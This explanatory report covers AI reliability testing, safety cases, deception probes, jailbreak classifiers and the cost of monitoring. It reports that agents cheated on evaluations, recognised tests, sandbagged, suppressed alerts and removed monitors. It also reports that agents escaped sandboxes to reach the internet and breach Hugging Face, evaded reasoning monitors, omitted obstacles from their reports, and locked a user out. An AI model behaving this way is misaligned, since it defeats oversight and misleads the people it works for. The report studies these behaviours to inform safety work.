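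For short tasks, length is a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes. The 99 per cent horizons in the table mostly fall in this range.

Cheating can affect the estimate even more than the number of tasks does. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such attempts, and METR considered neither figure reliable. With so few long tasks, a few disputed successes can change the estimate this much.

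METR published new measurements in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, so developers can't yet leave the design of reliability tests to the models.

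If time horizons keep doubling, reliability may rise too. Under a constant failure rate, each extra nine of reliability takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the latest pace. If an agent now completes 40-hour jobs half the time, then in just under three years its successors would complete them 99.9 per cent of the time. Under the Weibull curve in the table, this would take about four years. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow the same trend, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that nobody has data at 95 or 99 per cent, so it is only an assumption that the trend holds there.

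### Reliability in real work

METR's tasks are more forgiving than many jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that METR itself acknowledges that a program marks every task and that very few tasks punish a mistake heavily. Naam compared METR's results with figures that Google and OpenAI have published on their own staff's use of AI. He calculated that agents reach 80 per cent success on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests.

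At a constant failure rate, OpenAI's agents would then succeed at about 3.5 per cent of four-hour tasks (0.8^15). Their actual success rate was 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent in March, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Success evidently depends heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those to write software for running models. OpenAI cautions that staff may also have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain all of the rise since March.

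An average success rate also does not show whether an agent is consistent. On a test of financial analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, it would have a 91 per cent chance of success on each attempt. If it always got some questions right and always got the others wrong, its success rate would be 62.5 per cent, but users could learn which questions to trust it with.

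In 2026, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues proposed measuring consistency separately, along with robustness to small changes, how predictable failures are and how much harm they do. They tested 14 models and found that large recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

### How many clean tests it takes

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. Because ln 20 is almost exactly 3, the highest rate that remains plausible is about

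3/*n*.

Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 100. Supporting a claim of at most one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the system fails once.

Running three million trials may be affordable for short tasks that a program can mark. Construction-finance tasks cost 29 cents an attempt with Claude Opus 4.8, and at that price three million trials would cost about $870,000. But if a person needed ten minutes to check each result, the checking would take 500,000 hours.

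Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in the most critical systems. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that nobody could establish such a rate for software by testing. Doing so would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They showed that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing.

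The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Waymo's 56.7 million miles were enough to compare injuries but not deaths, because human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over that distance.

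Developers can copy software, unlike a car, so a million copies would complete three billion hours in 125 days. Giving them all realistic work and noticing every failure would be harder.

Testers can sometimes estimate the chance of a rare failure before it happens. They can use a language model's token probabilities to calculate how likely a prompt is to produce a particular forbidden answer, even if the chance is one in a billion. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that the highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the sample of prompts grows, and they used small samples to forecast the risk across far more prompts. The forecasts depend on later prompts resembling the earlier ones.

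### Why an aircraft part is easier to test

The 3/*n* rule also holds only if the trials are a fair sample of future use. An engineer who tests a hinge can list the loads and temperatures it will meet, and can use physics to infer some results without testing, since a hinge that holds 20 tonnes will hold 15. But a language model may answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it.

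Nobody can list everything people will ask a general system to do. Suppose an agent passes three million tests, but 1 per cent of its real tasks are of a kind the tests left out, and it fails one in ten of those. Overall, it will fail one task in 1,000, which is a thousand times the target rate. Some people will also search for requests that make the system fail, and a random sample of tests is unlikely to include these.

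Testing also has to start again with each new version, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Retraining changes the weights in ways that nobody can fully trace. If the change is small, some of the old evidence remains relevant, but there is no accepted way to calculate how much. A new harness or tool can introduce failures even when the model stays the same.

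Besides testing, aircraft makers keep critical parts simple, analyse how each could fail and build on designs with long service records. These methods are hard to apply to a frontier model, because it has billions of weights that no engineer chose and its developer usually replaces it within months.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. If it behaves well in every test but causes harm once in 10,000 real tasks, running more tests will not reveal the problem.

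In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Tests often contain clues, such as invented company names or suspiciously easy opportunities for misconduct.

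Some evidence suggests that a model can change its behaviour when it recognises a test, though it may not. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported in 2025 that special training had cut the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13 to 0.4 per cent in their tests. They also found that the models broke rules less often when their written reasoning mentioned being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) raises the possibility that models hold back in evaluations, which could make them look less capable than they are.

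A system that fails less often in tests isn't necessarily safer. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so obvious, since more serious problems would probably come to light too. It said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Testers can make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations or using copies of real workplaces. But a test that could cause real harm is dangerous, and the precautions that prevent the harm may reveal to the system that it is being tested.

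### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

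The developer starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to give a wrong dose no more than once in a million prescriptions. The developer might claim that the agent errs once in 1,000 prescriptions and that separate software misses one in 1,000 of those errors. Each claim needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, so about 6,000 tests would replace three million. However, the argument fails if the agent's mistakes tend to be the ones the software misses. Butler and Finelli made this objection to backup programs, and pointed out that testing whether failures are independent can take as long as testing the whole system.

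In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. A developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system can be trusted even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument gets weaker as models improve. The third depends on how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, which is particularly hard to establish.

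An argument can also be wrong. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed in 2010 why this matters most for very small risks. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that its reasoning is faulty, in which case the true risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake in the reasoning.

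Such mistakes have led to deaths. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case, completed in 2005, had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must already be safe.

Independent reviewers can catch some errors if they have enough time and access. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's interface before the model's release, and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a separate report on how far AI had accelerated the company's research. Outsiders cannot properly assess a safety case without seeing the evidence for it.

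### Release in stages

A developer can also release a system to a small group first, watch for failures and then add more users. Real use exposes the system to problems that no tester thought of, and it avoids the artificial details that a system could use to detect a test.

The number of completed tasks still grows slowly. A thousand users who each give an agent ten tasks a day would need 300 days to reach three million, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Early users may also be more careful than later ones, or use the agent for easier work. Someone also has to notice the failures, which is difficult when, for example, a wrong figure in a spreadsheet causes trouble only a year later.

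Staged release works best when failures are frequent enough to appear early and small enough to fix. If the first failure could be catastrophic, restricting the trial to a small group of users makes that failure less likely during the trial but no less severe. A developer can reduce the severity by limiting what the agent may do, for example by letting it prepare payments but not send them. However, the trial then provides little evidence of how the agent would behave without the limit.

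### Inspecting the model's internals

Since formal verification cannot yet cover a leading model's general behaviour, researchers look for warning signs inside the model. One simple tool, called a probe, multiplies the numbers inside a layer by a set of coefficients and adds up the results. Researchers train the coefficients so that the total is high when the model writes something deceptive and low when it is honest.

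In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such probes on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. When set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers in their tests. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence. If deceptive answers are common, missing even 1 per cent of them leaves a failure rate far above one in a million. A probe trained on known kinds of deception may also miss a new kind.

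Inspection may help most with models that recognise tests. In 2025 Anthropic reported finding patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising artificial situations. When its researchers suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so recognising the tests had probably made its ordinary results look better than they should have. But suppressing the patterns may also have disturbed the model's behaviour in other ways, so it wouldn't necessarily misbehave at the higher rate in real use.

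## What do fail-safes cost in use?

A probe can run while people use a model, and stop an answer or alert a person when its score gets too high. Any fail-safe in constant use takes extra computation and sometimes refuses useful work. People have to review its alarms, and other work may have to wait while they do. The developer may also give up some capability for safety, for example by keeping an agent off the internet.

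### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Suppose one in every million actions an agent takes is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million actions, it will probably catch the dangerous one, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the review takes about 83 hours. A company whose agents took a billion actions a day would need more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days to check the alarms.

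Nearly all the alarms are false because dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the same monitor would raise about one false alarm for each true one. Making an agent safer therefore makes each alarm more likely to be false. A reviewer who has dismissed 1,000 alarms in a row may well dismiss the next.

A second check can remove most of this work. Suppose a slower, more accurate program examines only the flagged actions, and passes 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones to a person.

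| Checks before a person looks | Dangerous actions caught | False alarms per million actions | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 1,000 | 83 hours |
| Two | 98% | 10 | 50 minutes |
| Two, but the second passes on 10% of harmless actions | 98% | 100 | 8.3 hours |

The last row may be more realistic, because different programs often flag the same harmless actions. The second check runs on only one action in 1,000, so even if it costs 100 times as much per action as the first, it adds 10 per cent to the computing bill. However, a dangerous action can now get through if either check misses it. The developer can compensate by making the first check more sensitive, since its false alarms no longer take up a person's time.

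### Filters that became much cheaper

Anthropic used this two-stage design to reduce the cost of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise conversations about making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of these classifiers, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also required 23.7 per cent more computation and raised the share of harmless requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the refusal figure came from 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to about 19 refusals. Anthropic's summary of that work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, notes that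 the increase was not statistically significant.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the later version, in which a probe reads numbers the main model has already computed. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1 per cent to the computation required.

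| System | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The saving in computation is large, but the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic claims an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 per cent in 2025 to 0.05 per cent. Compared with the first system in the table, refusals fell by only about a third, and they were slightly higher than with the two intermediate designs. Too few weaknesses were found to rank the newer systems reliably.

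A filter can also be useful when an attacker gets past it, because disguising a request to evade the filter can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on a doctoral-level science test. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. A cleverer disguise might reduce accuracy less.

These classifiers look for one kind of content. Monitoring an agent takes more computation, because the monitor has to look for data theft, destructive commands, unauthorised access and attempts to disable safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computation as running the monitored models. OpenAI's system also starts with probes and sends suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators.

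Even 20 per cent is small beside the general fall in prices. If the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman estimated from benchmarks, less than a month of progress would make up for it. But false alarms can interrupt work. When OpenAI's system raises a top-priority alarm, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

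### Useful work refused and ability lost

Refusals hinder legitimate work most where the same knowledge serves attack and defence. GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced security work, such as writing a working demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса* (2026). Defenders use such demonstrations to confirm that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to give vetted specialists fewer restrictions, which would reduce the problem for them but not for a small company's programmer who lacks that access.

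A refusal can also cause trouble when other systems depend on the agent. Mowshowitz quotes Sy Campos, whose company runs a group of cooperating agents. Campos says content filters stopped the lead agent when his co-founder asked about reproducing an old vulnerability to test a security product. Another agent then took over the group and locked the co-founder out of his main interface to it. This is only one person's account, but it illustrates why a stopped agent isn't necessarily in a safe state.

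Safety training, unlike filtering, changes the model's weights and can damage its other skills. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training GPT-3 to follow instructions and satisfy human raters made it worse at some tests of reading and translation. Mixing in ordinary pre-training text, a form of replay, greatly reduced the loss. The same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the scores of small models on many tests, but not those of models with 13 and 52 billion weights. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an average exam score of 73.7 per cent before this kind of training and 74.0 per cent after it, but the trained model was worse at estimating how likely its answers were to be right.

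Reasoning models may lose more from safety training than other models do. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that it made such models less accurate at reasoning. Training on flat refusals reduced accuracy much more than training on examples that included reasoning about the danger, but it also made the models safer.

No comparable measurement seems to exist for the leading models of late 2026. OpenAI described the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as its strongest yet, but its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If the safeguards lowered that score, other improvements more than made up for it. Mowshowitz found the new model more intelligent but less useful in many ways, though he did not blame the safeguards. Measuring their effect would require a comparison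 with the same model trained without them.

### Why two guards are worth less than they seem

Developers often stack safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two guards each miss 1 per cent of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.01 per cent. But suppose a tenth of each guard's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as a language neither was trained on. If *p* is the miss rate and *β* the share of misses with a common cause, the chance that both miss is approximately

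*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, that comes to 0.1 + 0.008 per cent, or about 0.11 per cent, which is 11 times the rate for independent guards. A third guard with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause alone makes all three fail 0.1 per cent of the time.

The classic evidence on common causes comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority result. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

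Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program.

The students had independently made similar mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. These mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. The shared faults Knight and Leveson had examined involved both universities.

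Adding a second program still made failure about 54 times rarer, compared with nearly 2,000 times if the failures had been independent. From the published counts, an average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while an average pair failed together about 13 times. The experiment used student programmers and one short program, and supporters of the method disputed it. Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded only that nobody should calculate the method's reliability by assuming independence, not that the method was useless.

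They also described systems that use two programs differently. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs produced different results. The Airbus A310's flap control disconnected itself in the same situation, since the aircraft could land safely without it. This design protects against any fault that makes the results differ, but only where there is a safe state to fall back on. It fails when both programs produce the same wrong result.

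Cost used to limit such duplication, because *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports renewed experiments with multiple versions. But if one model writes every version, the versions may share more faults than the students' programs did.

Guards built from similar models have the same problem. The models may have learned from much the same text, and their developer may have trained them on the same examples of harm, so an attack disguised in a way those examples don't cover could get past both. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two separate classifiers were more alike than those of a probe and a classifier. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Adding a different method of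 checking therefore helped more than adding a second model, even though the researchers had trained all the guards on similar data.

An agent that can reach its own safeguards can be a common cause of their failure. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had suppressed safety alerts during a coding task and another had removed a monitor, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Both had interpreted routine instructions as permission. If several safeguards send their warnings through the same channel, an agent can defeat them all by blocking that channel.

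### What the safeguards of 2026 cost

These problems had practical consequences in 2026. *When AI agents slip the leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all admitted their agents had tried to reach outside websites in ways that exceeded their instructions. The best-known case was in July, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

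OpenAI stopped its leading models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then checked the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. It cited the July incident and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security brought "great cost and delays", but gave no total. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

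On 20 September, another OpenAI model found a way onto the internet during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, staff had other agents attack the research systems and fixed the weaknesses this exposed.

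The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a 25-day delay makes that length about 15 per cent shorter at any given date than it would have been. The true loss was probably smaller, since other research continued.

OpenAI also replayed its records of the July incident through the new monitoring system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff could have prevented the breach by acting on such an alarm. But OpenAI built the system after studying the incident, so the replay is not a fair test of how well it would catch a new one.

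Looking for past misconduct is also expensive. OpenAI's review of its agents' past actions reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day, and the company has notified over 100 organisations of possible unauthorised activity.

In late September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited nearly two months for an upgrade, GPT-6.2 Astra, which didn't solve every problem. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found the new model better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

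The clearest case of giving up capability for safety is OpenAI's decision, announced in October, to train its most advanced models without internet access until safeguards improve. The company acknowledged that a live connection is useful for teaching web skills, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. It built a substitute from saved web pages and simulated sites, but this cannot reproduce everything a model would encounter online. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would mean moving research teams into them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's less drastic policy isolates the models but not the staff.

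### A fixed expense or a growing one?

Optimists can compare this to aviation. An airliner carries duplicate controls, and its maker spends years proving that it is safe, yet flying remains affordable. On this view, the pauses of 2026 were one-off delays needed to build proper defences. Consistent with this view, the computational overhead of Anthropic's filters fell from about 24 to 1 per cent, and OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20 per cent lower per token than GPT-6 Astra.

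Others expect fail-safes to become a greater burden as systems become more general. Anthropic's filters became efficient at recognising a few subjects that people can describe in advance. A general agent can take a much wider range of harmful actions, many of which are harmful only in context. Deleting a file, for example, may be what a user wants or a disaster. Tools can also be dangerous in combination, and the number of possible pairs rises from 45 with ten tools to 4,950 with 100. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI's attacking agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected its research systems to the outside, so each additional connection may need its own defences.

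Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against." Someone has to set that boundary by deciding what each agent may do. This work takes longer when the agent can do more, and cheaper computation cannot remove it. Arora also expects current monitors to miss slow, persistent attempts and plans that are visible only across several agents. Catching these requires examining long histories from many agents, which is much more expensive than checking each action on its own.

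The comparison with aviation is also weaker than it looks. A manufacturer can spread the cost of certifying an airliner over decades of flights by nearly identical planes, but AI developers have to repeat much of the testing for each new model. They can reuse monitoring software and secure research systems, so those costs will probably level off.

The cost of setting boundaries and judging doubtful cases is more likely to grow as an agent becomes more general. A company can limit this cost by giving an agent only the tools and permissions for one job. An agent that only prepares invoices is fairly cheap to guard, but the company gives up much of the versatility that would make AGI worth having.
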